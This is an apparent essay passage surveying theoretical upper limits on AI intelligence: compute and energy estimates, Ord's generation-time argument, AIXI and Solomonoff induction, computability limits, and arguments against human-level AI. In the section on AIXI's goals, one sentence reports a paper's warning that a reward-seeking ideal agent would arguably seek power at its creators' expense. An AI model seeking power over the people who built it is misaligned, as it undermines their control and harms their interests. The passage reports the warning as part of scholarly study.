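This is still the best-founded of the three estimates because astronomers know the Sun's output well. The doubts are about whether anyone will build the collectors, and how quickly.

### Software

The estimate for software starts from how much computation a person needs to learn what an adult knows:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

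Forethought compares this with a future GPT-6 trained on 10²⁹ FLOP. It got that number by assuming that GPT-6 would be as large a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be five orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-6's training. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, which gives 9 to 15, and takes the midpoint, 12.

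The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 is almost certainly too high for the model OpenAI released under that name in 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's training compute, but GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest models of 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁶. If hardware performance and spending kept growing at the rates given earlier, 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year, the largest models of 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that chip supply could allow training runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, so 10²⁹ fits the end of the decade better. Using 4 × 10²⁷ instead reduces the gap to human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.6, and the total becomes about 8 to 14.

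Estimates of the brain's computation are just as uncertain. They defensibly range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which changes the result of the comparison by up to a factor of 10,000. It is also unclear what each amount of computation achieves. A large language model learns dozens of languages and parts of law, medicine and programming, which no person does in 30 years, but it may be worse than a child at learning a new game from a few examples. Some of the model's extra computation therefore goes toward breadth, and better software couldn't eliminate all of it.

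The 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain come from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who list their reasons in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
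| Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals and purely local learning | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Sharing internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. They admit that the size of several of the gains is hard to know.

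The largest item is also the weakest. It relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, under which a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it is trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter (adjustable number). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, its closest equivalent to parameters, and Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. By that standard the brain is far too large for its data, and a better-balanced model could match it with four to five orders of magnitude less compute.

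The law does give a saving of that size, but the balanced model it recommends would have only about 250 million parameters and train on about 8 billion data points. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Constantin recalls in *The Transistor Cliff* that its output tended to degenerate into repetitive noise after about a paragraph. The law implies that a model smaller than GPT-2 could match a human brain, so it clearly doesn't apply to brains in this way. Perhaps a second of human experience contains much more than one piece of text, or perhaps the brain's surplus synapses let it learn from less data. Without this item, the list adds up to 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

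Epoch found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much larger gains. But reductions in the compute needed for the same performance must eventually run out, because nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce one word. Davidson and Houlden instead estimate how much more AI could do with the same compute, and they think there is much more room for that kind of improvement. That is plausible, but it also means that the historical record can't confirm their numbers.

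Some estimates are lower. Cannell considers the brain reasonably efficient in software as well as hardware, and expects some room for improvement, but not much. Cannell concedes that this argument is less firm than the one about energy. Critics in the same discussion objected that its main example is human vision, which is weak evidence about general reasoning.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes an earlier, lower guess from Davidson that a self-accelerating burst of software progress would last for two or three orders of magnitude. That guess concerns how long progress would keep speeding up, while the later estimate concerns where it would end, so the two don't really conflict. Davidson and Houlden's model uses r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up while r is above 1. Their median guess is that r starts at 1.2 and falls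 steadily to zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With 11 orders of magnitude to go, progress would speed up for about the first two and slow down for the other nine.

Here are the sums with the inputs changed as above:

| Source of improvement | Forethought, 2025 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 (9 to 15) | 11 (8 to 14) |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | 6 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
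| More chips, energy from Earth | 5 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| More chips, energy from the Sun | 14 | 15 to 16 |
| All three, energy from Earth | 23 | about 22 |
| All three, energy from the Sun | 32 | about 32 to 33 |

The totals hardly change, but this agreement is little reason to trust them, because the revised range for software still includes the doubtful figure for undertrained brains. If that figure is wrong by several orders of magnitude, the error would outweigh every other correction in the table.

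### Why progress may stop earlier

Progress could end well before any of these limits. Software research needs computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case where AI systems take over the research while the number of chips stays fixed. A million automated researchers would have to share the same machines, and each new generation of AI could take months to train.

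Davidson and Houlden model replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, which would provide 900 times as much research labour. If labour and computing power matter equally to research, and some work is duplicated, software progress would become only about 15 times faster. They use a more cautious median of 8. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by about 40%, which suggests that scarce compute hinders research but doesn't stop it.

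Better software also eases the compute shortage, because if each experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Forethought therefore thinks that the bottlenecks would slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating. This seems reasonable for small experiments, but less so for discoveries that appear only in the largest training runs, because a fixed stock of chips may not be able to support more of those runs.

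Past forecasts of bottlenecks are a reason for caution about claims that limits are near. Constantin calculated in 2023 that if the speed of moving data to and from memory limited training, compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Constantin had listed better memory and more efficient algorithms as possible ways around the limit.

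There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. In some models of self-improving AI, ability reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on what he calls the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. Let T₁ be the length of the first round, T₂ that of the second, and so on. Ability can become infinite in finite time only if both of these hold:

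- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite number.

If the first round of improvement takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and ability grows without limit in that time even if every round adds the same amount. But if every round takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, so ability is still finite at that date even if every round multiplies it by a million. The same can happen when rounds keep getting shorter. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date.

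Real rounds of improvement very probably have a minimum length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains unless the rest improved too. In a scenario Ord considers plausible, growth speeds up as machines replace people in each round, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

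This result rules out infinite ability on a fixed date, but it doesn't lower the upper limit on ability or mean that progress will be slow. If each round took six months and raised effective compute tenfold, effective compute would grow by 12 orders of magnitude in six years. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what to measure, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

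### What an order of magnitude is worth

It is not known how much intelligence an order of magnitude of compute adds. Treating all orders of magnitude of effective compute as equal is also a simplification. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the usual definition of effective compute assumes a software improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale, although some improvements may help large models more than small ones.

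Estimates of how much more compute would raise AI ability, measured against differences between humans, vary widely. Redwood Research guesses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession, along with three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. (One standard deviation takes a person from the middle of a field to about the top sixth.) Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Redwood Research also gets 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase from the relation between brain size and IQ, and says its preferred figure of 1.2 has "huge error bars".

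*Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* estimates that the human range of about 90 IQ points spans roughly two orders of magnitude of effective training compute, or three standard deviations per order of magnitude. A rough calculation by Davidson and Houlden gives 100 IQ points per order of magnitude, or nearly seven standard deviations. For the 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from software, these conversions give about 36 and 80 standard deviations, and a third gives about 14. Human variation probably extends no further than seven to nine standard deviations above the median, so all three results are beyond anything observed. The fall in a model's error at predicting text doesn't provide a conversion beyond the human range either.

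Some abilities might not improve with effective compute at all. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. On tasks without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited compute.

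## The mathematically ideal agent as an upper bound

Another way to look for an upper bound is to ask how well an agent could do with unlimited computing power. It would still start without knowing what kind of world it was in, so it would need time to learn from experience.

The best-known mathematically ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds it from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and the standard theory of planning under uncertainty. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate and starts by giving simpler worlds a higher probability. It rules out worlds that conflict with what it observes, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds.

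### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose someone wants to predict the fifth bit of a sequence that begins 0101. If every five-bit sequence is equally likely, then 01010 and 01011 are equally likely, so the first four bits don't help.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for sorting objects into two classes. Every algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, when every possible way of assigning the classes is weighted equally. A learner that treated all possibilities as equally likely would expect a green sky tomorrow as much as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

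*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning how to learn. If every series of problems is equally likely, a learner can learn nothing about the next problem from past ones. It therefore has to start with an assumption that some series are more likely than others, which it can't get from experience.

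A learner can avoid the theorems' conclusion by using a non-uniform prior, which gives some possibilities higher starting probabilities than others. Some symmetrical non-uniform priors still leave all algorithms equally good. Lattimore and Hutter prove that Solomonoff's prior does give an advantage, although they call the advantage in their proof "extremely weak". How much the theorems matter in practice depends on what real problems are like, according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Nearly all possible long strings of bits are patternless, but photographs, text and scientific measurements are full of patterns. It is therefore reasonable for a learner to favour patterns, though no one can prove that this will keep working.

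### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed preferring simple explanations and measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give an example from intelligence tests. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers but gives 58 next. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

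Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence of bits x this probability:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here ξ is the Greek letter xi, and Σ means a sum over every program p whose output starts with x. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p), and ^ means "to the power of", so each extra bit halves a program's weight. All the programs run on one fixed universal computer, the reference machine, which can imitate any other computer. If the reference machine ran random coin flips as its program, ξ(x) would be the probability that its output started with x.

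A small example needs only three programs, with invented lengths:

- Zeros, 2 bits long, outputs 0 forever.
- Coin, 3 bits long, outputs random bits.
- Alternating, 4 bits long, outputs 010101 and so on.

Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Dividing each by the total gives starting probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. After each new bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's probability by the chance it gave to that bit, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the sequence is 0101, the probabilities change like this:

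| Bits seen | Zeros | Coin | Alternating | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The predictor makes one error, when it predicts another 0 after the first. The 1 that follows rules out Zeros. No bit rules out Coin, but its weight falls relative to Alternating's with every bit, because Alternating predicts each one with certainty. Solomonoff induction weights every possible program in the same way.

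### How fast anything can learn

If some program can output the whole sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most K errors, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to ξ, so the probability ξ assigns to the bits seen so far can never fall below 2^(−K). Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so ξ falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times, however long the sequence is. In the example, Alternating is four bits long, so the predictor could have made at most four errors.

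For partly random sequences, errors never stop, but the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Hutter gives Solomonoff's result that the squared differences between them, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most about:

½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

Here μ is the true probability rule and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the total is about 350. On average, the prediction can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, even in an endless sequence.

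No method can guarantee much better results. For any predictor, we can build a sequence by making each of the first n bits the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and every later bit zero. A program only slightly longer than n bits can output this sequence, but the predictor gets the first n bits wrong.

A predictor can beat Solomonoff induction on particular data if its code already contains extra information about that data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that its advantage, measured in bits, can't exceed the amount of this extra information by more than a small constant. A program that already contained next year's sports results would predict them very well, but nobody can write that program this year. No amount of computing power removes this upper limit on learning. For example, a machine can't work out a randomly chosen 1,000-bit password from 100 bits of evidence.

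### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step the agent acts, and its world responds with an observation and a number, the reward. AIXI then finds the plan p with the highest value of:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

The sum covers every program q that simulates a world and would have produced all of the agent's past observations and rewards in response to its past actions. V(p, q) is the total reward the agent would get by following plan p in world q from now until a chosen final step. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. AIXI takes the next action in its plan, observes the result, drops the programs that predicted a different one and repeats the calculation.

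The formula also determines when AIXI explores. Suppose slot machine A always pays 5 coins. Slot machine B pays either nothing every time or 10 coins every time, and the program for the world where it pays nothing is two bits shorter. That world therefore has four times the weight of the other, which gives it a probability of 4/5. With one play left, B has an expected payoff of only 2 coins, so AIXI plays A. With ten plays left, A would pay 50 coins in total, while trying B once and returning to A if B pays nothing has an expected total of 56. AIXI therefore accepts a likely loss on the first play to learn which machine pays more.

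Someone still has to choose the final step, or some other way of weighing near rewards against distant ones, and Genewein and colleagues note that no choice is uniquely correct. The goal doesn't have to be a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to much more general goals, and warns that the reward-seeking version would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense.

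### The Legg-Hutter score and what AIXI's optimality means

Legg and Hutter built their score from the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score of an agent π. The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect there. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it could only play chess, which is fairly complicated. A trivial program that kept a table of which actions had brought rewards would score higher.

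For a given reference machine and a given way of weighing future rewards, AIXI has the highest possible score. The score is an agent's expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds with Solomonoff's weights, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this average. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because one of the worlds never gives any reward, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

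AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game with twenty $10 notes on a table. The player gets each note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". After twelve rounds, any intelligent player would say "Yes" again, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

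No agent can avoid every trap of this kind. If one of two identical doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, any rule for choosing fails in one of the two possible worlds. Hutter accepts that the limit on prediction errors therefore has no equivalent for agents that act. A predictor learns the right answer after each error, while an agent that picks the wrong door may never be able to correct its mistake.

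A specialised system can also beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues explain that a fair comparison with a trained language model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, the model might do better on a narrow benchmark, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the tests became broader. AIXI is therefore an upper bound on general ability.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

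AIXI needs the exact value of ξ, which no program can calculate. Calculating it would require solving the halting problem, because it involves determining which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so.

A direct proof also shows that Solomonoff induction is incomputable. If a program could carry it out, another program could run that program and output the opposite of each predicted bit. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would get every bit wrong, which contradicts the limit of K errors.

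A computer can still approximate ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer. The estimate never falls and approaches the true value, but nobody can tell in general how close it is. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or definition than an algorithm.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for up to t units of time per step. Each program proposes an action and estimates the resulting reward. AIXItl uses only programs that it can prove never overestimate the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. By a measure based on these provable estimates, it is at least as intelligent as any other agent with the same limits on length and time.

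Each step takes on the order of t × 2^l operations. For programs of up to 300 bits, the length of about 37 characters of text, that is 2 × 10⁹⁰ times t. Even if t were a single operation, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer as fast as physics seems to allow, would need about 10³² years to choose one action.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that needed far less computation. It replaced the set of all programs with a restricted family of prediction rules, and exhaustive planning with random sampling of possible futures. It learned to play small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man.

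Computable agents can, in theory, come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with an agent that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table. If k is large enough, rewards after those k actions hardly affect the score. Someone would have to know AIXI's actions to fill in the table, and its size would grow exponentially with k. But the result means that incomputability alone doesn't keep machines a fixed distance below the upper bound.

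### General predictors must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that no short, practical program is almost as general as AIXI, at least for one demanding meaning of "general", even though AIXI's own definition fits on one line. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited data and computing time, and is counted as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making errors.

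The proof uses the same trick of outputting the opposite bit. For any predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate the sequence that contradicts its every prediction. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits must itself contain about n bits, and Legg constructs one that needs only slightly more.

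We also can't identify the most powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Beyond some value of n, which Legg estimates at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, no proof can show that a particular program learns to predict all computable sequences of Kolmogorov complexity up to n, even though such programs exist. Legg concludes that developing very general prediction methods must eventually become mainly experimental. The results also apply to agents that learn from rewards, since these agents have to predict their rewards.

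These limits are less restrictive in practice than they sound. The paper also shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit, once n is large enough. The sequences that require complex predictors take longer than that to generate, and 2ⁿ steps for the 300th bit would take the ultimate laptop 10³² years. A machine is very unlikely to meet such a sequence in nature. However, the simple predictor is itself far too slow to be practical, so a fast general predictor might need to be complex for other reasons.

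### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This matters little for prediction in the long run, because one universal computer can simulate another with a translation program of fixed length. Changing the reference machine therefore changes the limit on errors only by a constant.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI may never recover from a bad choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, they construct a reference machine that assigns most of the probability to an environment where any deviation from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating doesn't have this effect. If the policy guesses only every third bit correctly in a prediction game, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

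The score has the same problem. With a rigged machine, an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum, and ordinary AIXI can score almost zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They also show that another kind of optimality proved for AIXI is trivial. No agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable world and better in some, but the same is true of every agent, because there is always a world that rewards exactly what that agent does.

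Strange machines like this one are hard to rule out, even if nobody would choose one. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But requiring that a machine can easily imitate a normal one doesn't exclude the rigged machine, which may need only ten extra bits to do so. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. With enough exploration, it will eventually do well on average whatever its prior, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

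Ebtekar and colleagues suggest giving the reference machine access to everything its designers know, including existing software, data and the internet. A short program can then download and use any existing language, so the original choice of machine matters much less. This works well for prediction but only partly solves AIXI's problem, which comes from never testing a false belief. It does still help AIXI, because a prior based on real knowledge is much less likely to contain absurd threats.

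### AIXI's place in its own world

AIXI considers only computable worlds, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so its hypotheses include no world that contains it or a second AIXI. It treats itself as outside the world, sending actions in and getting observations back.

This matters most when agents have to predict each other. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. To allow for possible worlds that contain such agents, they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. They prove that the agent's hypotheses then always include the true world, so several such agents can predict one another consistently.

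Including the agent in its own world can also change which action is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A standard agent playing against an exact copy of itself treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it. The agent Meulemans and colleagues describe takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right, so in a world with copies, which agent is best depends partly on which theory of rational choice one accepts. The agent Meulemans and colleagues describe is still an ideal that no computer could run exactly.

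### Whether the average over all worlds matters

People care about how machines perform in this world, whereas the Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average of performance over all computable environments. An agent could in principle score lower than another and still be better at medicine, engineering and everything else that people want done. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a justification for the weights.

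Genewein and colleagues accept this criticism as fair. Restricting the average to relevant worlds would require strong assumptions about which worlds those are, and AIXI would lose many of its guarantees. They prefer to rely on data, because an agent that has learned from a large amount of information about our world has already discarded most of the irrelevant ones. This seems to be the best available reply, and it fits the results on prediction, where any advantage over Solomonoff induction has to come from knowing something in advance. But it makes the upper bound depend on what the machine already knows, so an agent that has read the internet has a different upper bound from one that starts with no data.

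### From AIXI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuous scale, measured by the Legg-Hutter score, with AGI partway up, ASI well above it and AIXI at the top. On this view, ASI could keep improving towards AIXI without ever reaching it, and even the most advanced ASI could not learn from data more efficiently than AIXI.

No one knows how far apart these points are. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the score into a practical test by running agents in randomly generated programs, but the exact score, like AIXI, is incomputable. Even the human score is uncertain. Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not do especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

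Compression links the theory to large predictive models. Developers train a language model to give a high probability to each next piece of text. The usual penalty for errors, logarithmic loss, equals the number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions, so lower loss means better compression. Solomonoff induction compresses any computable sequence to roughly the length of the shortest program that generates it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that training on a huge variety of text can count as a rough, resource-limited approximation of universal prediction. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues pursued the idea directly by training neural networks on the output of random programs instead of human text.

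AIXI combines a good predictor with planning. Developers add planning to models by training them with rewards and by letting them search through possible steps before they act. Genewein and colleagues think these arguments give some reason to expect that present methods could reach ASI without hitting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. But they call the arguments incomplete, and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of existing models.

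Whether neural networks prefer short programs is also unsettled. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting that fits the training data is therefore more likely to compute a simple function. That would help explain how such networks avoid the no-free-lunch problem, but narrow networks aren't quite the same as short programs, and practical training doesn't pick settings at random.

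Even if the link holds, it doesn't show how much computing power a given approach to AIXI would need. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources to improve their score at a steady rate.

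## What no algorithm can do, and what none can do fast

Some tasks, such as calculating AIXI's choices exactly, are impossible for any computer program. Many others are possible in principle but may take far too long. In the 1930s, mathematicians proved the main limits on what programs can do at all. Most claimed limits on speed are still conjectures, and AI systems overturned several of these in late 2026.

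### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof starts by supposing that such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
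2. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

The proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so better hardware doesn't help. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends the limit to nearly every question about how programs behave. For example, no program can always tell whether another program will ever delete a file.

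These theorems rule out a method that always works, but not one that works often. Existing software tools can prove that many ordinary programs stop, but the tools give no answer for the rest. A more intelligent machine could handle more programs, and it could keep improving without ever handling all of them.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

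A slightly weaker version follows from the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then solve the halting problem by checking all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the question. Turing's theorem rules this out, so for some programs the system has no proof either way. Those programs must run forever, because if one stopped, a record of the run would prove it.

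Mathematicians who work from the same axioms as a machine face the same unprovable truths. Both can add a new axiom, but the enlarged system has unprovable truths of its own. Gödel's theorem therefore gives people no advantage over machines unless people can recognise mathematical truths in a way that no program could copy.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no algorithm can prove everything a human mathematician can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures everything that a mathematician could ever prove. Gödel's method produces a statement G that, if F is consistent, is true but can't be proved in F. According to the argument, the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so F doesn't capture everything the mathematician can prove. The same argument applies to any other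 formal system.

The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the mathematician knows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but a system that described a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by inspection that it was free of contradictions. The system may in fact contain contradictions. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published axioms that Bertrand Russell showed to be contradictory. A machine that reasoned like a person could make the same kinds of mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to an inconsistent system.

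Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if we are machines, we can't know which ones. This seems right, and it doesn't rule out computers that match everything people do. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the result would limit only ordinary computers. Penrose suggests that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, but engineers might learn to build devices that use the same processes.

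### Is human-level AI mathematically impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical but argue that machines can't match it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case from their 2022 book. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a natural and social environment.

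Landgrebe and Smith's main reason is that such systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. Their counterexample is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and eventually almost everything. Machine learning relies on future data resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that no sample of the past represents, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

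The obvious reply is that brains are physical systems. It has three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes according to physical laws.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as desired.

The third step is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It is stronger than the original Church-Turing thesis, which covers only what a person could calculate by following mechanical rules. Some computer scientists also apply the original thesis very broadly. In Computational Complexity's *What is a Computer?* (2026), for example, the theorist Lance Fortnow counts a postal service and an auction as computers.

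Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation would need the exact starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, without predicting the world around it.

The answer about measurement is correct, but in giving it Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation may be possible in principle and deny only that anyone could obtain the model. Their claim is therefore a forecast about what people will manage to build, and evidence could refute it. Turing's theorem is very different, because its proof derives a contradiction from the mere existence of a program that decides halting.

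It also seems to me that their view of the brain undermines their argument. They write that the brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. A finite physical system can therefore cope with an unpredictable world without a complete model of it. A machine wouldn't need to predict the world either, only to respond to it as well as a person does. Its builders also wouldn't need to copy a brain particle by particle. Evolution produced brains without any model of them, and developers train neural networks without writing down the rules the networks end up following.

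Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of text missing from their training material. Their essay is dated 9 October 2026, and before the end of that month AI systems had published a proof that nobody had found in 27 years. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike running a company or raising a child, so the proof is weaker evidence about open-ended work. They are probably right that changing conditions are a weakness of trained models, which is a reason to expect difficulty, but they haven't shown that success is impossible.

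### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Suppose someone is deciding which of three people to invite to dinner, under four conditions:

- Ann, Ben or Cara must come.
- Ann and Ben can't both come.
- Cara comes only if Ann does.
- Ben comes only if Cara does.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible guest lists. Two of them work: Ann alone, and Ann with Cara. If Ann also refused to come without Ben, none would work.

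The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that meet every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, has the form "this or that or the other". In 3-SAT, each clause involves at most three variables. Checking a proposed solution is quick, because a computer only has to go through the clauses once. Finding one may be much harder, since n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings.

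P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in computer science, and most experts think the two are different. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Problems whose clauses have at most two variables can already be solved in polynomial time (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

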